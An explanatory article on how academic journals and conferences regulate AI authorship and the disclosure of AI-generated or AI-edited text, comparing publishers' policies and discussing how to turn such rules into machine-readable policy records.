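# Journal and conference rules on disclosing AI-generated text, and how they are turned into machine-readable rules

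## Background: AI authorship, disclosure and rules a machine can read

In 2023 academic journals and conferences (venues) began to adopt rules on how researchers may use artificial intelligence when they write papers. The rules cover whether an AI system can be an author and what the human authors must tell editors and readers about the AI tools they used. Almost every venue refuses AI authors, but disclosure rules differ, sometimes sharply. Editors write the rules in ordinary prose, and researchers and toolmakers have since started to rewrite them in a form that software can look up and apply. They are doing this partly because some researchers now hand much of a paper to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

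### What a language model adds to a manuscript

Most of these tools are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM produces text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Much of what researchers do with LLMs when they write falls into three simple cases.

Suppose a researcher has written "The samples was heated during two hours" and asks a language model to correct the grammar. The model returns "The samples were heated for two hours." The content and nearly all the words are still the researcher's. If the researcher instead pastes in a finished but clumsy paragraph and asks for a clearer version, the model may merge sentences, reorder them and replace most of the vocabulary, but it starts from a paragraph that a person wrote. If the researcher types six lines of notes, with the sample size, the method and the main results,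 and asks for a results section, the facts come from the researcher but the model writes all the sentences.

Correcting grammar and rewriting a paragraph are both AI-assisted editing, meaning changes that a language model makes to wording a person wrote first. The section drafted from notes is AI-generated text, meaning wording that a language model produced first, even if a person edited it later. The category depends on who wrote the first version, however much it changes afterwards. Awkwardly, this means a paragraph that the model rewrote completely counts as editing, while a section it drafted still counts as generated after the researcher has spent an afternoon reworking it.

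Readers usually cannot tell from a text how AI was used to produce it. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) point out in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that a peer review can read the same whether a model only corrected it, expanded it from the reviewer's notes or wrote it outright, although a venue may permit one of these uses and prohibit another. The same is presumably true of manuscripts. Often only the author knows how a text was produced, so venues depend heavily on authors to report it.

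Models also find literature, write code, analyse data and suggest ideas. Both definitions concern only wording, so they exclude these contributions, but many venues have rules about them too.

### How the rules began

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late January 2023, Stokel-Walker's news report in Nature, *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, had identified four papers and preprints that credited an AI tool as an author. A preprint on medical education listed ChatGPT among its 12 authors. The journal Nurse Education in Practice published an editorial with ChatGPT as co-author, but its editor-in-chief called the credit an oversight and promised to correct it. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, credited ChatGPT as an author of a perspective article in Oncoscience. In June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the neurobiologist Almira Osmanovic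 Thunström and a colleague had posted a paper that listed GPT-3, an earlier model, as an author. One journal rejected that paper after review, and another accepted it with GPT-3 still listed as an author.

Machine learning conferences were among the first to respond. In its 2023 call for papers, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) prohibited text from a language model unless the text was part of the paper's experiments. After authors asked what this meant, the organisers explained in *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* (2023) that they were banning text produced entirely by a model, and that authors could still use one to edit or polish their own writing. They said they were being cautious. ChatGPT was less than two months old, and nobody had settled who owned its output or whether that output was plagiarism. The organisers planned no automated checks and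 would investigate a paper only when someone raised a significant concern.

The 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) set different rules depending on what the model had done (ACL, 2023). Authors did not have to report using a model to polish their text or using a predictive keyboard. If a model described well-known concepts, authors had to specify where and convince reviewers that they had checked the result. If a model suggested a research idea, the organisers advised authors to acknowledge the model and then search for the human source, since the idea had most likely come from someone else's work. The organisers discouraged papers in which a model supplied both the ideas and the text, but let authors argue their case to the reviewers.

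The big general journals followed at the end of January. On the 26th, Nature's editors announced two principles for all Springer Nature journals: no LLM can be an author, and researchers who use one should document this in the methods or acknowledgements, or in another suitable section if the paper has neither. A day later Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, announced a much stricter rule in an editorial in Science (2023). He barred authors from using any text, figures or images made with AI tools, argued that such text is plagiarised from ChatGPT, and classed violations as scientific misconduct. The ban did not cover data sets that researchers deliberately generate with AI as part of a study. Science has since replaced this rule.

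Bodies that advise many journals then took positions. On 13 February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) rejected AI authors and told human authors to disclose which AI tool they used and how, whether for writing, images or data analysis. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added guidance on AI to its recommendations in May 2023, according to *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)*, a notice from the European Medical Writers Association (EMWA, 2023). In January 2026, ICMJE gave AI its own section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which extends the duty of transparency to reviewers and editors.

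So within half a year of ChatGPT's release, these bodies agreed about authorship but not about text. Science treated an AI-drafted paragraph as misconduct, while Nature accepted it with a note. A March 2023 guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen, *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT*, criticized major publishers for focusing on the obscure matter of chatbots as authors and ignoring the many other uses. This is a little unfair to Nature and COPE, which both paired the authorship rule with a disclosure rule. But the post was right that the difficulty lay in the other uses, because only a handful of researchers had ever tried to credit a chatbot, while a great many would have to work out what to disclose.

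### Why a model cannot be an author

The usual argument against AI authorship turns on what authors undertake to do after the writing is finished. Its best-known form relies on the conditions in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, where authorship joins credit to responsibility. An author must

1. contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data,
2. draft the paper or review it critically,
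3. give final approval to the version for publication, and
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity get investigated and resolved.

All four are necessary. A contributor who meets only some of them belongs in the acknowledgements.

A model may well do enough to meet the conditions on contribution and drafting. Matt Hodgkinson, a research-integrity manager at the UK Research Integrity Office, acknowledged to Stokel-Walker that a tool might make a significant scholarly contribution. The condition on approval is harder to meet, because approving a paper means consenting to its publication, which involves signing a licence and declaring conflicts of interest. COPE holds that AI tools can do neither, because they are not legal entities. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) adds in *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly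 Manuscripts* that in most jurisdictions an author must be a legal person. Marušić (2023) also argues, in *JoGH policy on the use of artificial intelligence in scholarly manuscripts*, that a chatbot cannot understand what an author's role is or what a conflict of interest statement means.

A model cannot be held accountable for a paper either. If a reader finds an invented reference two years after publication, someone has to answer the journal's letter, check the records and bear the consequences of any retraction. A model can do none of this on its own account. It therefore fails two necessary conditions for authorship, and the human authors are responsible for the whole paper, including the parts a model wrote.

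The argument against AI authorship does not depend on the quality of the model's work, so better models do not by themselves weaken it. The argument also does not rule out AI-generated text. A person can meet ICMJE's drafting condition by reviewing a draft critically, so a researcher who designed the study and carefully revised a model's draft can be its author. To ban the text itself, Thorp had to rely on a separate requirement that work be original.

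The demand that authors answer for a whole paper is easier to challenge. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, discusses Levy's objection that in large collaborations many human authors could not answer for the whole paper either. A statistician on a genomics paper, for example, may be unable to defend the laboratory work. If that inability disqualifies a model from authorship, it seems to disqualify the statistician too. Mirończuk replies that contributors need only be able to understand, justify and defend the claims within their own contribution, a capacity Mirończuk calls authorial warrant and says models lack.

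That reply will not persuade anyone who thinks a model can defend a claim, and current models can often produce a decent defence on request. ICMJE's accountability condition arguably gives a plainer answer, because it requires a commitment to see that questions get resolved. The statistician can make and keep that commitment without knowing the laboratory work, but nobody can hold a model to it, even if the model generates the same promise.

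### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025, reversed the usual ban on AI authors. Its organisers, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, required every paper to have an AI system as first author and allowed humans as co-authors. They argued in Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) that the ban gives researchers a reason to hide or play down what AI did.

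*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the remaining 253, human experts also reviewed the 79 with the best scores, and the organisers accepted 48. An automated check then searched the web for every reference in the 253 papers. Only about 44% of the papers had no flagged references. A flag means that the search found no match, which does not prove that the reference was invented, but submitting authors also reported that many references were hallucinated and needed substantial human oversight. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that human co-authors must check references carefully.

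This is roughly what we would expect from the accountability argument. The conference showed that models could do most of the work on a paper, though people still did the checking. The organisers had waived the requirements that an author approve the paper and answer for its errors, so the conference gave no example of a model doing either. Newer models may invent fewer references, but people would still have to answer for the errors that remain.

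The organisers also had authors rate AI's share of the work on a four-level scale, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI, at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. AI received the top rating at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, which Bianchi and colleagues take as a sign that better papers had more human input. The evidence is thin, because the difference is between about seven accepted papers and the eleven that the rate among submissions would predict. The share with mostly AI work at every stage was also nearly the same for submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%), and the ratings are the authors' own estimates. Still, because everyone answered the same questions on the same scale, the organisers could add up the answers across 253 papers, which would be very hard to do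 with free-form acknowledgements. They recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist.

### What disclosure is for

A disclosure statement is the passage in a paper or submission form where authors report which AI tools they used and what they used them for. Editors and researchers give several reasons for wanting one, and the information authors need to report depends on the reason.

One reason to disclose AI use is reproducibility. *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure*, a December 2025 International Science Council consultation paper by Kari Weaver and Bert Seghers, argues that disclosure helps others understand and reproduce research, and trace which papers are affected if someone later finds a fault in a model. Readers need to know the tool, its version and the step at which the researcher used it, and probably the prompts as well. These details matter much more when a model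 classified the data than when it corrected punctuation, because nobody tries to reproduce a paper's prose.

To hold people accountable for a false claim, an integrity committee has to know who checked the model's output and how. In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, a post for the publisher JMIR Publications, Leung (2026) recommends that authors state what AI did, where they applied it and who verified the results, partly so that reviewers can spend their limited time on the science. To give credit correctly, a reader has to know which passages or ideas came from a model and whose earlier work may lie behind them.

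Disclosure can also reduce trust. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 lay participants in the United States trusted a researcher less, and expected less accurate work, when the researcher delegated parts of a study to a language model rather than to a PhD student. The participants were not told how anyone had checked the output, so the result may apply more to bare disclosure statements than to full ones. Weaver and Seghers hope that a common standard would remove the stigma, because everybody would then disclose in the same way.

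A statement such as "We used ChatGPT to improve the manuscript" does little for any of these purposes, because it names a product without a version, identifies no passage and mentions no check. A longer statement would do better, but Mirończuk argues that even a full account of model use cannot establish that the authors understand the resulting claims and could defend them. One author may ask a model for candidate references and then read and judge each one, while another may leave the choice of sources to the model, and both could truthfully write that they used a model to suggest citations.

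### What makes a rule machine-readable

A journal's policy is machine-readable in the useful sense when someone has broken it into fixed questions, each with an answer from a short fixed list, so that software can look up the answer and get the same one every time. A policy on a web page does not yet meet this standard, even though any computer can open the page and a language model can summarise it. For example, the answer to whether a model may be an author could be "no", and the answer to whether authors must disclose grammar correction could be "yes", "no" or "not stated". A policy in this form, with named fields and fixed values, is a policy record.

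Early conference rules show why the conversion takes care. Whoever encodes a rule has to find its trigger (the condition that requires disclosure) and its exemptions (the uses that authors need not report). ACL's new checklist question applied if authors had used writing assistants "in any way", but further down the same page the organisers exempted spell checkers and polishing. A record based on the question alone would require authors to report every spell check. ICML's call for papers, without the later clarification, reads like a ban on polishing too, and the rule covered only 2023. The governing policy (the rules that apply to a manuscript given its venue, article type and submission date) may therefore be spread across several pages and expire within a year. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia complain that venues scatter their rules across handbooks, calls for papers and blog posts, so that nobody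 can attach them to a particular submission or audit.

Vague wording is harder to deal with than rules scattered across pages. ICML allowed "light editing", but it is not obvious whether that includes having a model completely rewrite a clumsy paragraph. A person has to decide and enter the answer in the record, or mark the point as unclear.

Several groups would use such records. Authors want to know what a venue requires before they submit. A writing agent needs to know before it starts drafting, because disclosure does not make a prohibited draft acceptable. Weaver and Seghers want disclosures that AI agents can generate as well as read. A submission system could use a record to show authors the right questions and hold back uploads that lack a statement. Integrity offices need the rule that was in force on the day of submission, and researchers who study policies want to compare hundreds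 of journals without rereading each one. These users can tolerate different amounts of error. A researcher counting policies can probably accept one wrong entry in fifty, but an author who relies on that entry may face a misconduct inquiry.

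## Finding the policy that applies to a manuscript

An author looking for a journal's AI policy will often find several pages that could apply. The journal, its publisher and the society that owns it may each have a policy, and any of these may defer to an ethics body such as COPE. The author has to work out which policies cover the manuscript and which one prevails if they conflict. Publishers do not always state which policy takes precedence, so the author sometimes has to infer it.

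### Where a journal's rule comes from

*Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) is an edited account of a panel at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a statistics conference, where five current and former journal editors compared their AI rules on 2 August 2026. The rules came from different sources. Statistics in Medicine follows its publisher, Wiley, whose policy also covers other journals. A former editor of The American Statistician gave one summary for both that journal and the American Statistical Association. JAMA, a general medical journal, has its own detailed rules, with further limits on letters and opinion pieces. The Annals of Statistics had no AI policy at the time, though its general standards still applied. The editors were not speaking officially for their journals, so the panel is better evidence of where rules come from than of what an author must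 do today.

The usual layers of policy, from most general to most specific, are the ethics body, the publisher, the learned society, the journal or conference, the article type or conference track, and the year. A more specific layer may inherit the rule above it, narrow it or override it.

Journals and conferences often take their disclosure rules from another organization. Of the 35 computer science conferences with disclosure policies in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), 29 borrow closely from a society's policy. JKP's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* adopts ICMJE's recommendations and names the section and version (January 2026). *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* reports that ICMJE has revised its text more than once, with the previous revision in April 2025. A journal that promised only to "follow ICMJE" would therefore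 leave authors unsure which version applies.

The University of Vermont Press follows COPE's position in its *AI Policy* but also refuses manuscripts developed with substantial use of generative AI. JAMA generally permits authors to use AI, but the rules vary by article type. Authors may use it on a research paper, with full disclosure, but may not have it draft an opinion piece. Conferences can override their own rules every year with a new call for papers.

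A sensible working rule is to follow the most specific page that covers a question and use the more general pages to fill the gaps. For example, if a journal's instructions for letters cover only text, its general rule on figures still applies to a letter. This rule is less safe when the specific page is more permissive. An author whose journal seems to allow something its publisher prohibits should get the editor's answer in writing.

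In practice, the author can proceed as follows:

1. Open the venue's own instructions for the article type or track and, for a conference, the right year.
2. Follow every reference upwards to the society, publisher or ethics body, and read those pages too.
3. Check the scope and date of each page, and set aside those that cover something else.
4. Look at the questions in the submission form, which may ask for more than the public pages do.
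5. Ask the editor about anything still unclear, and save the reply.

Third-party summaries of a policy can conflict, so the policy page itself has to be checked. For example, on JAMA's guidance, RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) lists generating references among the things AI must not do, while Yan and colleagues report that JAMA discourages it.

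### Journals that are stricter than their publisher

Taylor & Francis supports using AI for tasks such as exploring ideas and helping with code. But it warns that some of its journals may allow AI only for improving language, in which case the journal's rule applies. It advises authors to consult the editor before they submit. It is better to ask before writing, because a paper already drafted with a model may break the journal's rule.

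The Open Library of Humanities (OLH), a non-profit publisher, has a base AI policy that its individual journals may extend. *The Making of OLH's AI Policy* (Everett, 2026), by its managing editor, describes this arrangement. OLH does not generally ask authors to declare minor uses of AI, but its journals can ask for more, and some want authors to disclose AI tools used to produce video scholarship.

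Some publishers' pages tell an author more about a journal's AI policy than others. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) compared the public policies of 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals in March and April 2026. All nine Elsevier journals had the same policy. Wolters Kluwer had no central policy, and its eight journals ranged from one with strict limits on AI use to one with no policy at all. The University of Chicago Press's *AI Guidelines* prohibit authors from using AI to write or rewrite text, but they cover only books. The press sends journal authors to each journal's own guidelines, so an author who found the *AI Guidelines* by searching for the publisher's name could easily apply the wrong rule.

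Researchers can also confuse publisher policies with journal policies. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Ganjavi and colleagues in which 24% of the 100 largest publishers had guidance on generative AI, compared with 87% of 100 highly ranked journals. Kelly and colleagues quote the 24% as a share of journals, which makes the growth in journal policies since then look much larger than it was.

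### Pages that conflict

Two pages from one publisher may seem to conflict only because they cover different kinds of work. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* allows authors to use AI for explanatory images such as flow charts. Its *Generative AI Policies for Books and Commissioned Content* prohibits AI images unless they are part of the research method. Someone writing for a journal should follow the journals page. If a journal has invited the author to write a review, the author should ask the editor whether it might count as commissioned content.

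The books page is also inconsistent. Its section for authors allows AI help with synthesising literature and organising content, but its sections for editors and reviewers describe a policy that allows AI only for improving language and readability. The narrower description looks like a leftover from an earlier version. Authors should rely on their own section but save a copy of it, because an editor who has read only the editors' section may suspect a breach.

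Some journals also display outdated policies. A journal on a Ukrainian platform still has Elsevier's old rule in its *Policy on Generative AI*, which limits AI use to improving language and readability. Kelly and colleagues found a journal that had moved to a new publisher but still displayed the old publisher's AI policy. Such policies can be hard to distinguish from deliberately stricter ones. Another publisher's name in the text or a date before the move suggests that the policy is outdated, but neither is conclusive because the editors may agree with the old rule. Until an editor confirms which rule applies, following the stricter one is safer, and the author should record the conflict as unresolved.

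### Venues with no AI policy

If a journal's own pages do not mention AI, the publisher's site is the next place to look. Kelly and colleagues found no AI policy for one of four Wiley journals, although Wiley has a central policy. That journal most likely inherits Wiley's rule and has not told its authors. They also found a medical journal whose detailed policy appeared only on the publisher's website.

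Sometimes nobody has managed to read a journal's policy page. The illustration company BioRender runs a tool for looking up journal policies, and its entry for the philosophy journal *Ethics* is labeled "source verification pending" because the publisher's site blocks automated visits. A record should distinguish an unread policy page from a finding that the journal has no policy.

Many policies cover AI but leave out particular uses. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* examined 100 journals, of which 84 mentioned AI. Of these, 79 required authors to disclose AI use, but 19 had no specific policy on using AI in manuscript writing, 24 had none on generating content and 29 had none on images. An author who finds such a gap should check the policy one level up before assuming that no rule applies.

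When no layer has an AI rule, a venue's general standards still apply, as they did at the Annals of Statistics. Authors remain responsible for the work, and plagiarism and invented data are still misconduct. But these standards do not cover whether an author should disclose that a model drafted the introduction.

A common default is to follow the strictest rule. SkillsCat's */submission-disclosures*, a set of instructions for AI agents that prepare disclosure statements, requires the agent to disclose the tools, the scope of their use and the authors' responsibility whenever a journal has no explicit policy. The stated reason is that "over-disclosure is free; under-disclosure is not."

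The warning about under-disclosure is fair, but disclosing too much can also hurt an author. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026), the editors of the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science require a full declaration, which they share with referees, and warn that the more AI has shaped a paper's argument or prose, the more likely they are to reject it without review. By contrast, Wiley's guidelines emphasise that AI use should not lead to automatic rejection, according to UKSG's *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use*. An author who writes to a journal with no policy cannot tell which attitude the editor holds, and a long statement about trivial uses may raise suspicion for no benefit.

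Full disclosure may also be impossible. Everett argues that authors can no longer realistically declare every use of AI, because so much software now includes AI features, some of which make unrequested suggestions. An audience member at the statistics panel had consulted many models in about a hundred interactions and could not reconstruct them all. Paul Albert, co-editor-in-chief of Statistics in Medicine, recommended reporting only that broad pattern. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at JAMA, said that details such as versions, prompts and dates are essential for evaluating and reproducing the work.

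It is unclear what the strictest rule would be. SkillsCat's default requires less than BJPS, which requires the exact wording of prompts in complex cases. If the author also looked for the strictest rule on using AI, it would be a ban on AI-generated text, which would be strange to infer from silence.

A better default is probably to disclose, in moderate detail, any use of AI to draft wording or shape the content, but not spelling checks. Disclosure still carries some risk of rejection, but an author can send a rejected paper elsewhere, whereas concealment can lead to a retraction. Anyone who plans to have a model draft whole sections should ask the editor first.

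Software that applies a default should label it as one. SkillsCat's agent marks the statement as default wording that the author must verify, but it uses the same label whether it finds no policy or cannot reach the site. A fail-closed tool stops and requests any required information that is missing, so it would prompt the author to open the unreachable page.

### Rules that change during review

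Review can take months, and a policy may change in the meantime. The JAMA Network, JAMA's family of journals, released new guidance in August 2026, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). RheumNow was summarising it ten days after the statistics panel. The policies of computer science societies have been steadier, with one to four mostly minor changes each since early 2023.

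BJPS is unusual in saying how its AI policy affects papers already in the system. The policy, published on 7 October 2026, applies only to new submissions, but the editors reserve the right to act on earlier papers if they judge that the authors' use of AI amounts to research misconduct. For example, an author who submitted in September 2026 and is invited to revise in January does not have to declare AI use in the original manuscript, but the editors can still act if the author used a model to fabricate a source.

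The clause does not specify whether the new rules cover AI that the author first uses while revising, or whether a rejected paper counts as new when the author reworks and resubmits it. The resubmitted paper probably does count as new, since it would normally start a fresh review. For AI first used during revision, the cautious course is to apply the old rule to the September manuscript and the new rule to the January changes.

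John Benjamins' *AI Policy*, last updated on 26 November 2026, requires disclosure at the time of submission and has no clause on papers already under review. For someone who submitted a week earlier, it would be simpler to ask the editor and send a statement with the revision than to argue that the new duty never arose. SkillsCat also treats a revision as an occasion to prepare new disclosures if the journal has adopted an AI policy since the first submission.

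### What to record

Authors may have to show later which rule they followed, so they should record the exact page, the date printed on it, the date they retrieved it and the layer it came from. A link alone is not enough, because the publisher can replace the text behind it. The printed date may not be enough either. Elsevier's journals policy is dated June 2026, but Elsevier announced the update on 18 August (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). An author who submitted in July would need a saved copy to prove which text was on the site that day.

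For an author who checked on 1 December 2026, some entries might look like this:

| Page | Date on page | Retrieved | Layer | Scope or open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BJPS | 7 October 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Journal | New submissions, except in cases of misconduct |
| *Generative AI policies for journals* | June 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Publisher | Elsevier journals, not books |
| Taylor & Francis | None | 1 December 2026 | Publisher | Journal may be stricter; ask the editor |
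| University of Chicago Press | 21 October 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Publisher | Books only; find the journal's own page |

The author should keep the article type, the submission date and any reply from the editor with these entries. Without this information, nobody can later tell whether the author used the policy page that applied to the manuscript.

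## Reading a journal's rule: what is allowed, what must be disclosed, and where

An author who has found the right page still has to get definite answers out of it. Five questions cover nearly everything a journal's AI policy demands about text:

1. Which uses of AI does the journal allow?
2. What triggers disclosure?
3. Which uses are exempt?
4. What must the disclosure statement contain?
5. Where does the statement go?

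Permission and disclosure are easy to confuse. A journal can allow a use but still require disclosure, or forbid a use even if it is disclosed. What triggers disclosure and what is exempt from it also need separate answers, because journals often state them in different paragraphs.

Policies are easier to compare when applied to the same three cases: a grammar correction, a rewritten paragraph, and a results section drafted from the researcher's notes. Almost every policy that allows the drafted section requires authors to disclose it, and many exempt the grammar correction. Publishers differ on the rewritten paragraph.

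Most publishers also have separate rules for images, which are usually stricter, and for peer reviewers, who must above all keep manuscripts confidential.

### Elsevier's policy, question by question

Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, the June 2026 policy announced in August, covers all five questions. Authors may use AI to summarise literature, find research gaps, generate ideas, organise content and improve their language. The list does not include drafting, but Elsevier's examples of inappropriate use include generating sections "without genuine intellectual contribution from the author", which suggests that an author who does contribute may have a model write sections. Elsevier would probably accept a results section that a model drafted from the researcher's own notes, provided the author then edits it thoroughly, as the policy also requires, but probably not an introduction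 generated from a one-line request.

Elsevier's disclosure rule covers any use of AI tools to prepare a manuscript, except "basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation". Authors should disclose "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". So using AI to correct grammar needs no statement, but using it to rewrite a paragraph or draft a section does.

Some edits fall between a basic check and a substantive change. If a model only replaces a dozen words with better ones, it has done more than check the text but hasn't restructured it. Under the general rule, the author should probably disclose this, because only basic checks are exempt. But an author who reads only the sentence about substantive changes could reasonably conclude that disclosure isn't required.

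Zhang's announcement is slightly broader and also covers changes to "content". The extra word matters when a small edit alters a claim. If a model changes "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain", the sentence structure hardly changes, but the claim is now stronger than the authors intended. The policy page is the rule, but an author who discloses under the broader wording complies with both.

Elsevier's FAQ exempts spelling and grammar checkers built into word processors, on the grounds that the policy concerns tools whose output could become published content. This exemption depends on the type of tool, whereas the policy's main text goes by what the tool did. The two tests gave the same answer when word processors only underlined mistakes, but they can conflict now that a word processor may also offer to rewrite a paragraph. It seems safer to go by what the tool did to the text.

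Authors also don't need to disclose specialist assistive technology for disabilities if they use it only for accessibility, or a reference manager if they leave its generative features off. They should declare AI that selects, collates, generates or edits references. They should also declare AI translation of their own writing, and someone who knows both languages and the science should check the translation.

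The disclosure statement must give the tool's name, the purpose and the extent of the authors' oversight. Elsevier's template has blanks for the tool and the reason, followed by a fixed sentence in which the authors confirm that they reviewed the content as needed and take full responsibility. Everyone who uses the template gives the same confirmation, so readers can't learn from it how closely the authors checked. Authors who want to describe their oversight properly will have to add a sentence. The template also has no blank for the tool's version, although Elsevier asks for the version when authors use AI to make a figure.

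The declaration goes in its own section of the manuscript, and Elsevier prints it with the article. Authors describe any use of AI in the research itself in the Methods section instead. For example, an author who had a model write the analysis code says so in the Methods, but one who only had a model tidy the formatting of code printed in the paper says so in the declaration.

### Rules with no exemption for small edits

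Under ICMJE's section on AI, authors should be transparent about using AI at any stage, including editing, and disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. The section has no exemptions, does not address whether a model may draft text, and does not specify where the disclosure goes. Read literally, it requires disclosure even when a chatbot corrects a comma. A journal that adopts ICMJE's text unchanged therefore requires disclosure in more cases than Elsevier does, though its editors may not have intended this.

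ICMJE tells journals to have their own policies, so it presumably expects them to fill these gaps. *AI Policies in Academic Publishing* (2026), a guide from the writing-software company thesify, reports that ICMJE recommends describing AI use in both the cover letter and the submitted work.

The American Astronomical Society (AAS), which publishes the *Astrophysical Journal* and several other journals, also requires disclosure for a broad range of uses, but it explains its rule at length. AAS's *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation*, posted on 9 September 2026, require authors to disclose any use of a language model in preparing a manuscript, including edits for clarity. The guidelines do not cover AI used in the research itself, such as for data analysis.

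AAS permits drafting with a model as long as a person supervises it, and gives examples of what supervision means. An author may outline an argument, have ChatGPT turn the outline into connected sentences, then read and correct the result. An author may not ask for an introduction and paste it in unread, even if they disclose doing so. A model may also translate a paragraph if an author reads and edits the English version. In all these examples, a person must read the text and make sure it means what the authors intended, which only the authors can know.

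This rule treats accessibility differently from Elsevier's. A dyslexic astronomer who uses a model to make a text more readable must disclose the use but need not give the reason. Elsevier's exemption for assistive technology covers specialist tools, so a general chatbot probably does not qualify.

An AAS statement should name the particular tool and say what the authors used it for. One of the society's own sample statements mentions only "machine learning tools" that suggested language improvements, so copying it would not satisfy the rule. Other samples are more specific and include the model's version. In the worked examples, the statement goes at the end of the article. Authors may also want to show the editor and referee which sections a model helped with.

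AAS classes undisclosed AI use as fraudulent misrepresentation, alongside plagiarism and presenting AI output as real data. The disclosure requirement is so broad that an author who forgot to mention a chatbot's grammar corrections would be in the same category as one who passed off invented data. However, the guidelines provide for "commensurate consequences", up to retraction and a ban, so editors can treat the two authors very differently.

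The AAS announced that its rules would take effect for new submissions later in the fall of 2026 and would require a disclosure statement for every paper. Its reviewer guidelines are in a companion document. An astronomer submitting in December should check whether the requirement is in force, though complying early does no harm.

### Oxford, Springer Nature and the others

Oxford University Press (OUP) updated its rules on 10 September 2026, after a survey in which most researchers were unsure what to disclose. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reports that OUP expects book and article authors to be transparent about "any significant use" of AI and to verify whatever a model generates. Using AI to draft the results section is surely significant and using it to correct grammar surely is not, but authors who used it to rewrite a paragraph will be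 about as unsure what to disclose as the researchers in the survey were.

Springer Nature revised its policies at about the same time, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature launches framework on use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Three months earlier, thesify's guide had described the publisher as exempting copy editing for grammar, spelling and readability from disclosure. The guide attributes the same exemption to Elsevier, which is misleading, because a model can hardly make a difficult paragraph readable without the changes to sentence structure that Elsevier wants disclosed. Authors submitting to a Springer Nature journal, including the Nature Portfolio titles, should look for the word "readability" in the current policy to see whether the exemption still covers it. The guide also reports that Wiley requires authors to disclose AI use at submission and, where relevant,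 in the manuscript.

JAMA has required more detail than most. *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, a comparison of publishers' wording, quotes its requirement for a "clear description of the content that was created", with the tool's name, version and manufacturer. *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*, a notice from a journal on a Turkish platform, appears to follow JAMA's guidance. It requires authors to take responsibility for the generated content and exempts "basic tools for checking grammar, spelling, references, and similar". These phrases may predate JAMA's August 2026 guidance, so they are useful for understanding the approach, but the new page is the source for the exact requirements.

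Comparisons of this kind go out of date quickly. *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* still lists Science as not allowing AI-generated text, although Science, which banned it in 2023, now allows it. An author who trusted the entry might withhold a paper that the journal would consider, or rewrite a section unnecessarily. PLOS has changed its policies more recently. Routledge (2026) explained the changes to authors and reviewers on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, so a copy of the PLOS rules saved in the summer is no longer reliable.

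### Restrictive journals and their reasons

Individual journals differ more than publishers do. The editors of BJPS describe their October 2026 policy as precautionary. They expect to revise it as philosophers reach a settled view and as AI changes. In the meantime they assume, without argument, that being too restrictive is less risky than being too permissive. Excessive strictness also harms people, mostly authors. A philosopher writing in a second language may have a good paper rejected without review because a model smoothed the prose. Whether that is worse than publishing arguments that nobody thought through depends partly on how often each would happen, which the editors do not estimate.

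The BJPS editors' other reason is stronger. They see philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons", which aims at understanding as well as truth. On that view, a model's argument is a poor contribution even when it is sound, so better models do not undermine the rule. But this reason does not support the part of the policy that strongly discourages using AI to improve readability or organisation, because an author who worked out an argument alone understands it just as well after a model has edited the sentences. For that part, the editors rely on referees' and editors' preference for an author's own phrasing.

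BJPS discourages these uses but stops short of prohibiting them, and it is more lenient about using AI to compile a preliminary reading list or write code for a formal model. Authors must declare all of these uses, as well as any use of software that merely includes AI features.

Another philosophy journal, *Ethics*, adopted an AI policy in December 2025. Its editors may punish breaches, possibly by banning people from submitting or reviewing, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025).

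The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) instead compares the authors' contribution with the AI's. Akira Kato sets out the test, which dates from July 2026, in *Generating the New World* (2026), a critical post on the journal's EJIL:Talk! blog. A submission must contain a significant intellectual contribution, and the named authors' intellectual contribution must be one that "clearly outweighs the contribution of Gen AI". A paper fails if the AI's part would have earned a human a place as co-author. Editors are to interpret this according to legal academics' best practice on authorship.

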